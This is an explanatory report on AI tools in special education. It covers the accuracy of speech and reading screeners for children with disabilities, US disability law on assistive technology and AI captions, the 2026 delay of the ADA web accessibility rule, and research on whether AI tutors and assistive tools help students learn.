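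Developers can reduce the harm by having software leave some words unscored. The reading screener that *KIRA* (2026) describes doesn't score a word if it picks up less than 60% of the word's sounds, so that a poor recording doesn't count as a reading error. However, it treats a word as skipped if it picks up no sounds, which could penalize a child who whispers. Lathouwers and colleagues tried a stricter approach, in which software accepts a recording only if its transcript matches the text exactly. The software accepted 42% of the quiet recordings and 18% of the noisy ones, and at least 98.3% of the acceptances were correct. A person would still have to listen to the rest, which would include most of a struggling reader's recordings.

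### Essays, dyslexia, autism and psychological reports

Automated essay scoring raises the same problem in writing. Tessa's spelling is poor. If a history essay is supposed to be graded only on evidence and argument, software that marks her down for spelling is measuring her dyslexia. In 2016 Buzick and colleagues compared human and automated scores on essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to graduate school. The average scores were similar for people with and without learning disabilities or ADHD. This is encouraging, but the test takers were adults, and the software predates today's language models. Similar averages can also hide individual errors. If software scores half of the dyslexic students a point too high and the other half a point too low, the errors cancel out in the average.

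Machine-learning screening for dyslexia does not have to involve speech. Rello and colleagues (2020) had more than 3,600 Spanish speakers play an online language game, and their model detected over 80% of those with dyslexia. A school would need separate evidence for English because its spelling is far less regular.

Megerian and colleagues (2022) tested autism diagnosis software that combines questionnaires with analysts' ratings of home videos. The software produced no result for about two-thirds of the 425 young children in the study. When it did produce one, 81% of its positive results and 98% of its negative results were correct. Leaving the other cases undecided made the software more trustworthy, but most families would still have needed a specialist. Doctors already had concerns about these children's development, so a larger share of positive results would be wrong if a school screened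 every child. A medical diagnosis also would not settle whether a child needs special education.

AI-drafted psychological reports can contain errors even when every test score is right. Suppose Tessa has a standard score of 85 on a reading test, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. About 16% of children her age score lower, so she is at the 16th percentile. A draft might include the claim that she answered 16% of the questions correctly, which is different and much more alarming. It might also include trouble with rhyming when nobody tested her rhyming, like the details that the IEP generators invented.

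The team must document and carefully consider information from a variety of sources, and a fluent report can make it look as if it has. A psychologist should write down her own conclusions before she asks for a draft. Otherwise she may edit an interpretation she would not have reached herself.

### The case for AI assessment

Human assessment has problems too. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Usefulness of Automatic Speech Recognition Assessment of Children With Speech Sound Disorders*, describe traditional speech evaluations as slow and often inconsistent. The Dutch transcribers disagreed about many words even though they could replay the recordings. Unlike software, an examiner can get tired and may score the last child of the day more harshly than the first.

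Fürst and colleagues also cite severe shortages of speech-language pathologists, unmanageable caseloads, and research showing that early therapy helps. A careful evaluation in May is therefore less useful to a first-grader than one in October. Defenders of AI can fairly ask critics to compare it with the child's actual alternative, which may be a long wait for a specialist.

This is a strong argument for using AI to decide whom a specialist sees first. If a pathologist needs 15 minutes to screen a child, screening 1,000 children would take her 250 hours. Seeing only the 170 whom the imaginary screener flagged would take about 43. She could spend another 15 hours on 60 unflagged children whose parents or teachers were worried about them, catch some of the 20 children the screener missed, and still save almost 200 hours. The district in Example 19 had the software to do this, but removed the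 pathologist from the process.

The argument is weaker when software replaces the specialist's judgment. Different examiners make different mistakes, so a second opinion can correct the first, but retesting a child with the same app, even at another school, may only repeat the app's mistakes. Parents who disagree with a district's evaluation can seek an independent one, sometimes at public expense, but they first have to suspect that the evaluation is wrong.

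### What evidence would justify each use

Van der Velde and colleagues organized their study as a chain of four claims, a structure that also works well for other tools. The claims are that the software's marks match what happened, that the tasks and children in the study represent those outside it, that the scores agree with established measures of the skill, and that the scores lead to sound decisions. How strong the support for each claim must be depends on what the school plans to do with the score.

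| Use | Evidence a district should ask for |
|---|---|
| Choosing which students a specialist sees first | Sensitivity and specificity in ordinary classrooms, with separate figures for English learners and students with speech impairments |
| Measuring progress toward an IEP goal | Word-by-word agreement with trained listeners for students who speak and read like this one, on the same version of the software |
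| Helping to decide eligibility | Agreement with full evaluations by qualified professionals, for children of the same age, language and suspected disability |
| Scoring essays | Agreement with human graders essay by essay, equally close for students with disabilities, including those who dictate |
| Screening for dyslexia or autism | Results from a whole school population, including how many children get no answer |
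| Drafting psychological reports | Counts of invented statements, wrong numbers and missing findings, checked against the psychologist's records |

Misconduct flags from proctoring software and AI detectors need validation too, because they can also mistake a disability for something else.

A short local trial can reveal serious faults, such as a microphone that fails in a noisy room, but it can't establish a screener's sensitivity. If a school tries the screener on ten students with known speech disorders and it flags eight, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. If it flags 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Few schools have 100 students with the same disorder, so states or vendors would have to pool results from many districts. They would also need to evaluate some of the children the screener cleared. In the example of 1,000 students, a random sample of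 100 cleared children would include only two or three with a disorder.

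## Assistive technology and access: when must a school provide AI, and when must it work?

A speech recognizer that gets one word in ten wrong is unreliable for assessing Tessa's reading, but she could still write essays with it, because she can have the text read back and fix the mistakes. Used that way, it is assistive technology, which IDEA can require a school to provide. Section 504 and ADA Title II add a separate duty of access.

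### What counts as assistive technology

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 300.5 Assistive technology device* (2014) defines the term very broadly, as any item or product system, off the shelf or customized, "used to increase, maintain, or improve the functional capabilities" of a child with a disability. It excludes only surgically implanted medical devices. A pencil grip qualifies, and a language model can too. A guide from DoDEA, the US military's school system, puts speech recognition software in the same high-tech category as eye-gaze systems.

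An assistive technology service is anything that directly helps a child choose, get or use a device. PocketLaw's *§ 300.6 Assistive technology service* reprints the federal list, which includes evaluating the child in her usual surroundings, buying or leasing the device, customizing, repairing or replacing it, and training the child, her family and staff. These services matter a lot with AI. If dictation software gets half of a student's words wrong, as commercial products did for speakers with severe dysarthria, the school has not met her need just by installing it. Someone has to try a better microphone, add her vocabulary or find another product.

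IDEA requires every IEP team to consider whether the student needs assistive technology, but the team can decide that she doesn't. The Department of Education's *Sec. 300.105 Assistive technology* requires a school to make a device or service available if the child needs it as part of her special education, related services or classroom supports. If she needs the device at home to receive FAPE, the school must let her use it there. A district can choose the cheaper of two products that both meet her needs, but it can't refuse a device she needs for FAPE because of the price.

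### Who did the work?

| Term | What decides it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive technology | The tool helps this student do something her disability makes difficult | Tessa's read-aloud software |
| Accommodation | The change leaves what the school teaches or measures the same | Read-aloud software on a science test |
| Modification | The change alters what the school teaches or measures | Read-aloud software on a test of reading words |
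| AI tool open to all | The school offers it to everyone | A chatbot on every student's laptop |

Read-aloud software is in three rows because "assistive technology" describes a tool, while "accommodation" and "modification" describe its effect on a particular task. If a student needs a chatbot that is already available to everyone, her team should still list it in her IEP, or she could lose it if the district cancels the subscription.

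The definition of an assistive technology device doesn't distinguish between helping a student with her work and doing it for her, since an essay generator also increases what she can produce. Teachers need to ask what the assignment is supposed to teach or measure, and then whether the student or the tool did that part.

If Tessa dictates a history essay using speech-to-text software, she still supplies the evidence and the argument, so dictation is an accommodation. On a spelling test it would be a modification, because the software would do the spelling. Some dictation programs also correct grammar, so a teacher grading sentence structure should have Tessa turn that feature off.

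**Organizing her ideas.** Suppose Tessa dictates nine points about the fall of the Roman Republic in the order they occur to her, and a language model groups them under three headings. This is a reasonable accommodation in history class, where the teacher grades what she knows. In an English class that grades organization, the model would be doing the graded work for her. Tessa's parents could argue that she needs the tool because her attention difficulties make organizing hard. That supports using it in history, but if the school has promised to teach her to organize, she needs practice. The model could instead prompt her to group the points herself.

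The teacher should also check that the outline contains only Tessa's nine points. If a tenth appears, about inflation, it came from the model.

If Tessa types the title into an AI tool and hands in the essay it generates, the essay shows nothing about her knowledge of Rome. An IEP team could still decide that a student with a severe intellectual disability will work from an AI-written text and answer simpler questions about it. That would be a modification, and the school should report it as one. If the school recorded an AI-generated essay as grade-level writing, the student's progress would look better than it was, and the team might cut services the student still needs.

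Leo, a hypothetical ninth-grader with cerebral palsy, can't speak and types by looking at letters on a screen. He types ten words a minute, so a 50-word answer takes him five minutes. His communication device speeds this up by suggesting whole sentences based on the few letters he has typed and what people around him are saying.

In the cafeteria this works well. Leo looks at "Can I sit with you?", the device speaks it, and he can reject the suggestion if he meant something else. In English class, the teacher asks why a character lied. The device picks up the question and offers three answers, one of them correct, which turns an open question into a multiple-choice one. Leo chooses the correct answer. He may have known it, but he also had a one-in-three chance of guessing it, or better if the device lists the most likely answer first.

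Taking the device away would be far worse, because Leo uses it to talk. For graded work, the school could limit the device to predicting single words, keep it from receiving the question, and give him more time. A log of the letters he chose and the text the device added would help his teacher judge the answer. If he reports pain or bullying using a sentence the device suggested, staff should ask him to confirm the report in another way.

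Doubts about authorship have a serious precedent in facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who can't speak while that person types. In controlled tests in the 1990s, researchers showed the two people different pictures and asked what the typist had seen. They found that the helpers were usually writing the messages without realizing it. Leo makes his own selections, so his claim to authorship is much stronger, but his school could run a similar test by asking him about a picture the device has no information about.

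### When a school bans AI but a plan requires it

Suppose Tessa's IEP lists the outlining tool for history and science, and her school then bans generative AI in all written work. The school must still give her the tool, because a general policy can't amend an IEP. To remove the tool, the district must change the IEP through the IEP team or by agreement with her parents, send prior written notice and explain how she will receive FAPE without it. A student with a Section 504 plan has similar protection, because schools must make reasonable exceptions to their policies for students with disabilities unless an exception would fundamentally alter the program.

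A district that blocks generative AI on student devices, as Los Angeles Unified did in September 2026, can unintentionally breach a student's IEP if the IEP lists a blocked tool. The district should check students' plans for such tools before it turns on the filter. It should also tell every teacher which students have permission to use them, since a teacher who doesn't know may accuse one of those students of cheating.

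The school does have some room to choose. If a privacy review rules out a consumer chatbot, the district can replace it with a vetted product that does the same job, as long as Tessa isn't left waiting. The team can make this easier by describing the function in the IEP instead of the brand:

> For history and science writing, Tessa will use software that sorts her dictated notes under headings without adding content. She will not use it for assignments graded on organization.

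The phrase "access to technology as needed" would leave her parents and the school arguing about whether it includes AI. For state tests, federal rules require states to identify accommodations that don't invalidate scores and IEP teams to choose from those, so a team can't decide on its own to allow a language model on a state writing test.

If Tessa's IEP doesn't mention the tool, the ban applies to her too, but her parents can ask the team to reconsider.

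### *K.M. v. Tustin* and equal access

A school can comply with IDEA and still break the ADA. Judge Marsha Berzon (2013) explained why in *K.M. v. Tustin Unified School District*, an opinion for the federal appeals court that covers nine western states. K.M. and D.H., two California high school students with hearing loss, had asked for CART, a service in which a trained stenographer types everything people say in class onto a screen. Their districts refused and offered other help.

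K.M.'s teachers thought she followed discussions well. In her own testimony, she described teachers as mostly audible, but classmates' comments and the sound on videos as hard to make out. Keeping up took so much concentration that she was exhausted by the end of each day. D.H. described the same strain, although she was making good academic progress. Lower courts ruled that both districts had provided a FAPE and that the ADA claims therefore failed.

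The appeals court reversed the rulings on the ADA. Under the Justice Department's effective-communication rule, a public school must take appropriate steps to make its communication with people with disabilities "as effective as communications with others". The school must provide aids such as real-time transcription where a student needs them to have an equal opportunity to take part, and it must give "primary consideration" to the aid the student asks for. IDEA does not require this comparison with others, and a student can earn good grades, as D.H. did, while missing much of what classmates hear.

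The ADA is more lenient than IDEA in one respect. IDEA requires whatever services a child needs to reach the law's minimum standard, regardless of cost, while the ADA lets a school refuse an aid that would fundamentally alter its program or impose undue financial and administrative burdens. The school must prove that the aid would do so, and the head of the school system or a designee must consider all available resources before giving the reasons in writing. The school must still do as much as it can short of that alteration or burden.

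The court did not order CART for either student. It sent the cases back for the lower courts to apply the right test, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the districts' appeals in 2014, according to the case comment *K.M. ex rel. Bright v. Tustin Unified School District*. The opinion relied partly on deference to the Justice Department's reading of its own rule, and the Supreme Court has since narrowed that kind of deference. The main holding would probably survive, because Berzon also based it on the differences between the two statutes. The Supreme Court later raised IDEA's minimum in *Endrew F.*, which may narrow the gap between the two laws, but it didn't replace IDEA's standard with the ADA's.

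If K.M. started high school now, her district might offer automatic captions instead of CART, in which a stenographer types the captions. Automatic captions could work well, and the district wouldn't have to pay for CART if it could show that they were equally effective. But a microphone on the teacher's desk picks up the teacher best, and K.M. could already hear her teachers, so the district would have to test the captions on a group discussion and a classroom video.

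### AI captions for a deaf engineering student

Example 14 of the withdrawn guidance from the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights applies this to a university, where IDEA gives students no rights. A deaf engineering student repeatedly tells the university, with specific details, that the AI captions provided for lectures get advanced engineering terms wrong. The university offers nothing else. The office would have opened an investigation under Section 504, because the student may not have received a necessary aid. If the university is public, the effective-communication rule applies too.

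The product's overall accuracy, which the university might cite, doesn't show whether the student can follow the lecture. Suppose 300 of the 7,500 words in a 50-minute lecture are technical terms. If the captions get half of those terms wrong and everything else right, they are 98% accurate, but the student has still lost much of the engineering. The student has to guess whether "I can value" was supposed to be "eigenvalue", which a hearing classmate doesn't have to do.

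The student's complaints probably understate the problem. A deaf student can spot a caption that makes no sense or contradicts a slide, but not one that turns "the load can't exceed" into "the load can exceed". To find errors like that, a hearing person who knows the subject has to compare the captions with a recording.

The university could first load the course vocabulary into the software and check whether that solves the problem. If it doesn't, the university needs another aid, such as a human captioner. Captioners also make mistakes with unfamiliar terms, so they need the lecture notes in advance. A university that tried these things and measured the results would be in a much better position than the one in the example, which kept providing a service it had good reason to think was failing.

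### The web and app rule

Until 2024, the ADA's rules required accessible websites without defining an accessible website. In April 2024, the Justice Department set a technical standard for the web content and mobile apps of state and local governments, including public schools. It chose Level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, which an international web standards body published in 2018. Level AA, the middle of three levels, has 50 testable requirements. Many of them bear directly on a chatbot or learning app:

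| What the student encounters | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| A "send" button that is only a picture of a paper plane | A name that a screen reader can speak, and a way to press it from the keyboard |
| A reply that appears while she is still in the typing box | Code that lets a screen reader announce the reply without her having to go and find it |
| A graph the AI tutor has drawn | A text alternative that serves the same purpose |
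| A recorded video lesson | Captions, and audio description of what the pictures show |
| Pale gray text | Enough contrast (4.5 to 1 for ordinary text), and text she can enlarge to 200% |
| A practice quiz that times out | Usually, a way to turn off, adjust or extend the limit |

A screen reader turns the contents of a screen into speech or braille. If an app's maker hasn't labeled the buttons, a blind student may hear only "button" for each one.

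The standard doesn't cover whether a tutor's answers are correct. Level AA also doesn't set a reading level, so a chatbot that replies to Tessa in dense paragraphs can pass. Advocates urged the department to adopt the newer WCAG 2.2, which does more for people with some cognitive disabilities. The department declined, saying version 2.1 was a better balance for governments and developers.

The rule covers content that a government provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". A district that licenses an AI tutor therefore has the same duty as one that builds its own, and it needs a contract that requires the vendor to fix accessibility problems, including any that a later update introduces. The rule also covers what teachers post. If a chatbot draws a diagram for a worksheet and the teacher puts it on the class website, someone must add a text description.

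The exceptions include one for password-protected documents about a particular person, which could cover a PDF of Tessa's IEP in a parent portal. If her father were blind, the school would still have to give him a version he could read, but he might have to ask for it.

### The 2026 delay

Larger governments had to comply by April 24, 2026. Four days before that, the Justice Department put the deadline back by a year.

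| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with 50,000 or more people | April 24, 2026 | April 26, 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | April 26, 2027 | April 26, 2028 |

For an independent school district, the threshold counts everyone who lives there, so a district with 9,000 students could easily be over it.

The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) justifies the delay mainly on the ground that the department had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments. School associations had said that districts lacked the money and people to comply, and a congressman had warned that AI could not reliably convert science and mathematics materials without human oversight. The department agreed that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate" this work at scale, and added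 that governments were using AI to produce new material that might be inaccessible. It also noted that families could sue districts that missed the deadline and recover their legal fees, and that the online version of WCAG links to explanatory pages that can change without notice.

The National Federation of the Blind (2026), a membership organization of blind Americans, sued over the delay in May. In its complaint, the federation objects that the department did not let the public comment beforehand, although two of the letters the department relied on were almost a year old. In one, higher education associations wrote that their institutions were preparing to meet the deadlines. The federation also points out that the rule names the 2018 version of WCAG and does not allow automatic updates. The suit also challenges a similar delay by the Department of Health and Human Services, according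 to Disability Scoop's *Trump Administration Sued Over Delay Of Accessibility Rules* (2026). The Health and Human Services rule covers programs the department funds, including some preschools.

The department's weakest reason for the delay is AI-generated content. If schools are producing inaccessible material faster than before, a later deadline lets more of it accumulate. The delay also exempts more documents, because the rule exempts many that predate the compliance date. Documents that students still need for a course are not exempt.

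Staffing is a more serious concern, but the published evidence for it is thin. One association surveyed 60 of its members, and the department reported, without giving percentages, that "many" districts would struggle. The department estimated that the delay would save $2.8 billion over ten years. About $1 billion of that comes from paying the setup costs a year later, and the other $1.7 billion or so comes from one fewer year of upkeep, a year in which the sites would have been accessible. The department couldn't quantify what people with disabilities would lose.

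The Department of Justice's 2024 analysis had estimated net benefits of $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion a year under the original dates, compared with $1.3 billion under dates a year later. The department replied that the $1.3 billion estimate was more realistic because some governments would have missed the first deadline anyway. That may be true, but a deadline can make some governments act sooner even if others miss it.

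The department also plans to reconsider the rule's substance and has left open the possibility of further delays, but it does not appear to have proposed any changes to the requirements yet. It still offers a compliance guide, *State and Local Governments* (2026). The new dates were apparently still in force in November, when Sims (2026) called the timeline tight in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*.

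When the department announced the delay, it acknowledged that the older duties apply in the meantime. A blind student who can't use her school's AI tutor can complain now under the effective-communication rule. The delay makes her case harder to prove, because she can't just point to an unlabeled button and a missed deadline and must show that the tutor doesn't work for her.

Districts buying software have little reason to wait. A large district that signs a three-year contract in December 2026 will reach the new deadline in under five months. Before signing, it could ask a student or employee who uses a screen reader to log in, ask the AI tutor a question and find the answer, all without a mouse.

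## Evidence on outcomes: do assistive technology and AI tutors help?

A blind student has access to an AI tutor if she can log in, ask a question and find its answer, but she may still learn no mathematics from it. Schools buy these tools for several purposes, and a tool that succeeds at one may fail at another.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Question | A measure for Tessa |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can she take part in the task? | Whether she can get through a science chapter in the time her class has |
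| Performance with the tool | How well does she do the task while using it? | Her score on questions about the chapter, with read-aloud software on |
| Learning that remains without it | What can she do with the tool off? | How many of 30 unfamiliar long words she reads correctly |
| Independence or participation | Does she do more for herself, or with other people? | How often she starts a reading assignment without an adult's help |

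A student can improve on one outcome without improving on another. Read-aloud software spares Tessa from having to decode a science chapter, so her score on the questions could rise on the first day. But it gives her no practice in breaking up long words, and she could still be reading 9 out of 30 at the end of the year.

An AI tool can improve students' performance while they use it but reduce how much they learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced math problems. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

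A student's independence depends on other people as well as the tool. Leo, the ninth-grader who types by looking at letters, may write excellent answers on his communication device but still say nothing in class discussions if nobody waits for him to finish typing.

Not every tool needs to improve what a student can do without it. Glasses, for example, help a student see without improving her eyesight. Tessa's team should judge the read-aloud software by how well she follows science when she uses it, and the specialist's teaching by how she does on the word list.

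### What an effect size means

Researchers use effect sizes to compare results from different tests. The usual one is a difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are:

> effect size = (average with the tool − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

On a reading test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.35 is about 5 points, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 64th. A randomly chosen student with the tool would score higher than a randomly chosen student without it about 60% of the time.

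By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Schools rarely see large effects. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 0.10 for randomized trials from preschool through high school. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average for human tutoring, one of the most effective things a school can do, at about 0.3.

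An effect size can look large for reasons unrelated to the tool. A 5-point gain produces a larger effect size in a remedial class where scores vary little than in a class where they vary more. If the standard deviation in the remedial class is only 7.5, the effect is 0.67. Studies without a comparison group also count ordinary growth as an effect. *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (Hill and colleagues, 2008) reports that American children typically gain about 0.6 standard deviations in reading between second and third grade. If a school gave an app to every second-grader, the app could appear to produce that gain even if it had no effect.

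### Reading and dictation tools

The best baseline for text-to-speech is a 2018 meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues, which pooled 22 studies of students with reading disabilities. Text-to-speech and similar read-aloud tools improved reading comprehension by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.56. The effect varied with study design. The gain is respectable, but it mostly reflects performance with the tool, since the students generally answered questions about a text they had just heard.

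A tool that helps on average may not help every student or with every task. *The effect of audio-support on strategy, time, and performance on reading comprehension* compared text alone with text plus audio for 18 secondary students with dyslexia and 17 without. On open-ended questions, the students with dyslexia scored 56% without audio and 55% with it, and audio increased their time from about 2.2 minutes to 3.1. On a summary task, they scored 90% without audio and 94% with it. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.35. But the extra time is a reason for a team to try the software with Tessa before assuming it will speed her up.

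In *Effects of Assistive Technology for Students with Reading and Writing Disabilities*, Svensson and colleagues (2021) tested whether training with reading and dictation apps led to lasting learning. They followed 149 Swedish students, some of whom had 24 sessions of the training. A year later, those students had improved on reading tests about as much as similar students without the training. The apps neither sped up their progress in reading nor held it back, which is a common worry among parents.

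There is less research on speech-to-text. MacArthur and Cavalier (2004) had 31 high school students, 21 of them with learning disabilities, write essays by hand, by dictating to software and by dictating to a person. The students with learning disabilities wrote better essays with the software than by hand, and their best essays when dictating to a person. The other students did about equally well all three ways. This supports dictation as an accommodation, because it helped the students with learning disabilities without giving the others an advantage. Recognition software has improved a lot since 2004, so the gap between software and a human scribe may be smaller now, at least for students with typical speech.

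Dictation may also improve students' reading and spelling. Raskind and Higgins (1999) had 19 students with learning disabilities use speech recognition for 50 minutes a week over 16 weeks, and compared them with 20 who had other computer lessons. The dictation group improved more in word recognition, spelling and comprehension. The early software may have helped because it forced students to check each word on the screen against what they had said. If so, students might learn less from a modern program that gets nearly every word right.

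### Single-case designs, word prediction and communication devices

Comparing two groups of 50 students requires 100 students with similar needs, and researchers studying a rare disability may not be able to recruit that many. Many researchers in special education therefore use single-case designs, in which they measure one student, or a few, many times under different conditions and compare each student's results across those conditions.

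A reversal design, also called A-B-A-B, is much more rigorous than a case study that describes what happened to one child. The researcher measures the student without the tool (A), with it (B), without it again and with it again. Suppose a student contributes to two class discussions a week without a new device, nine with it, two while it is being repaired and ten when it comes back. A good month is unlikely to explain that pattern.

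A reversal works well for testing how a student performs with a tool but poorly for testing learning, because a student shouldn't forget what she has learned when the lessons stop. Researchers who study learning more often use a multiple-baseline design, starting the teaching at different times for different skills or students. Suppose an AI tutor begins teaching Tessa words ending in *-tion* in week 4, words with Latin prefixes in week 7 and words ending in *-ology* in week 10. If her score on each set of words stays flat until the tutor starts teaching that set and then climbs, the tutor explains the gains better than general progress or her reading specialist's help does.

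A single-case study can establish that an intervention worked for particular students. It can't estimate the average benefit for all students with the disability, and researchers may be more likely to publish the cases in which something worked. The results are more convincing when other teams repeat them. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal program that reviews education research, at one time looked for at least five acceptable single-case studies by three separate teams, covering 20 cases in total. Effect sizes from single-case studies also tend to be much larger than those from group studies, partly because they measure change against the variation in one student's performance rather than the variation among students, so the two aren't directly comparable.

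Much of the evidence on word prediction, in which software suggests the word a student is typing, comes from single-case studies. In one by MacArthur (1998), five children with learning disabilities and severe spelling problems wrote to their teacher in a journal. Four of them spelled 42% to 75% of their words correctly at first, and all four rose above 90% with software that predicted words and read text aloud. This is strong evidence that the software helped those four write something their teacher could read, but it doesn't show that they learned to spell.

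Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) ranges from picture boards to speaking devices like Leo's. Ganz and colleagues (2012) pooled 24 single-case studies of picture systems and speaking devices for people with autism, and found large effects, especially on communication. Millar, Light and Schlosser (2006) checked whether AAC discourages children from speaking, as parents sometimes fear. In 27 cases from well-designed studies, nobody lost speech and most gained some, usually a modest amount.

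Researchers can also test AAC in group trials. Kasari and colleagues (2014) ran a randomized trial with 61 children with autism, aged 5 to 8, who spoke very few words. All the children had play-based communication therapy. Those who also had a speaking device from the start said more on their own initiative, including what they said through the device. For a child who barely speaks, communicating more is a gain in participation as well as performance. This evidence makes AAC one of the better-supported tools in this field.

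### Abandonment, training and support

Assistive technology can't help students who don't use it. In the best-known study of abandonment, Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 American adults with disabilities and found they had completely stopped using 29% of their devices. People were more likely to give up a device if whoever chose it hadn't considered their opinion, if it performed poorly, if their needs had changed, or if it had been easy to get. The study is old and covered many wheelchairs and walkers, so a school shouldn't expect the same rate for software, but the reasons still apply. For example, a ninth-grader who finds a robotic voice embarrassing will probably mute it.

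Students sometimes abandon a tool because they have made progress. A student may stop using a reading tool, for example, because she can now read. Her team should find out why she stopped before it removes the tool from her plan.

Training the people around the student matters too. Kent-Walsh and colleagues (2015) reviewed 17 single-case studies in which researchers taught parents, teachers and aides to communicate better with someone who uses AAC, for example by pausing long enough for a reply. The people using AAC generally communicated more as a result, even though their devices had not changed.

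Students can also stop using an AI tutor without anyone noticing, because their accounts stay open. A district that counted accounts would report a successful rollout even if students barely used the tutor. In a June 2026 study from a Stanford University center, described by LA School Report, students were supposed to spend two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI tutor. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

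### AI interventions for students with disabilities

The most recent meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of intervention using artificial intelligence for students with disabilities* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), pooled 16 studies and found an average effect of 1.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.58. An effect that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 90th, and is about four times the average effect of human tutoring.

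The 16 studies that Park and colleagues reviewed are too weak to establish that AI tools help students with disabilities. Only one was a randomized trial, and four had no comparison group. Park and colleagues graded the studies on the What Works Clearinghouse standards. None met them without reservations, six met them with reservations, and ten failed. The interventions also have little in common beyond being labeled AI. They include a chatbot for English conversation, glasses that prompt children to recognize emotions, a game that students played for four minutes in total, and a swimming program with simulated backstroke.

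The one randomized trial found a much smaller effect. Voss and colleagues (2019) gave the emotion-recognition glasses to 40 children with autism to use at home, while 31 others continued their usual therapy. The children with the glasses improved by about 4.6 points more on a standard scale of social skills. The scale's standard deviation is 15, so the effect is about 0.3 standard deviations. Parents supplied the ratings and knew which children had the glasses, which could have inflated the effect.

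Park and colleagues tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes more often than failures, and concluded that there was none. One of their tests calculates how many unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to make the average effect statistically insignificant, and the result was 26,220. This number is less reassuring than it sounds because it mostly reflects how large the published effects are. If weak study designs inflated those effects, they inflated the number too.

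The paper also concludes that AI works better when it supports teachers than when it replaces them. That may well be true, but its analysis did not test this. The analysis compared interventions by who led them, and found almost identical effects for researchers (1.58) and teachers (1.60) and a smaller effect for caregivers (0.41). Only one of the 16 studies reported training the people who delivered the intervention, and only one checked whether they had delivered it as planned.

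Park and colleagues also did not list single-case designs as eligible, though they accepted studies that tested a single group once before and once after an intervention. This is odd, because single-case designs provide stronger evidence for a student with a rare disability than those studies do.

More randomized trials exist outside this sample. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* covers 24 of them, 17 published in 2024 or later, on people with neurodevelopmental and cognitive disorders. But attention, self-regulation and daily living skills are quite different from the reading and mathematics goals in most IEPs, so a team would need to check whether a given trial measured a skill its student is working on.

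### A misread finding about bias

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities* (Paglialunga and Melogno, *Brain Sciences*, 2025) reviewed 11 studies with 3,033 participants. All 11 reported positive results, but none had a low risk of bias.

The Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) cites those ratings directly after a warning about algorithmic bias and says that none of 11 major AI interventions was "Low Risk" for bias. A reader would naturally take this to mean that all 11 products might treat some students unfairly.

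Paglialunga and Melogno used two standard checklists to rate the studies' risk of bias, which is the chance that a study's design gave a misleading answer. This could happen, for instance, because the students who got the software were already doing better, or because the people scoring the tests knew who had used it. Neither checklist measures whether an algorithm makes more errors for Black students or for students with speech impairments, so a study could rate poorly even if the tool it tested was fair. The policy brief's explanation, "a lack of randomized trials", could account for a risk of bias in the studies but not for discrimination by an algorithm.

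The percentages the brief repeats from the review, 70% at moderate risk and 30% at high or serious risk, also need correcting. In the review's own study-by-study ratings, 7 of the 11 studies (64%) were at moderate risk and 4 (36%) were at high or serious risk.

The ratings are a reason to distrust the size of the benefits. Paglialunga and Melogno call unanimous success statistically improbable and suspect that failures went unpublished. They also found almost no long-term follow-up, so the studies can't show what students retained. Four of the 11 studies also appear in Park and colleagues' meta-analysis, so the two reviews partly rely on the same evidence.

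Some of the individual results are still informative:

- Sixty Arabic-speaking children with dyslexia took part in a study of reading comprehension. Those who worked with ChatGPT outscored those with traditional lessons by 1.66 standard deviations, an effect so large that it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.
- In a Nigerian study of 205 students with dyslexia, users of the text-to-speech app Speechify gained 15.2 points in reading, compared with 10.2 for students who learned in collaborative groups.
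- In a Swedish study of arithmetic, AI practice had an effect of 1.63 on pupils with mathematics difficulties. Plain memorization had an effect of 1.94.

The Swedish result is the most useful of the three because it compares AI with a cheap alternative, flash cards. The pupils had scored in the bottom quarter on a first test, and such pupils tend to improve on a second test even without help, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than either method's result alone. A school that saw only the 1.63 figure might buy the software without considering flash cards.

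### Trials of AI tutors in ordinary classes

Researchers have run much larger and better trials of AI tutors with students in general. These four have pointed in different directions.

| Trial | Students | Average effect | Students with disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone | +0.26 SD in mathematics after eight weeks | No separate result |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial mathematics students in 18 Tennessee middle schools | +0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year | No detectable difference from other students |
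| Liu and colleagues | Classes of 30 instructors at one US university | −0.37 SD in final grades | Headline result combines all students |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 at 19 universities | +0.26 to 0.32 SD on exams without AI | Main results combine all students |

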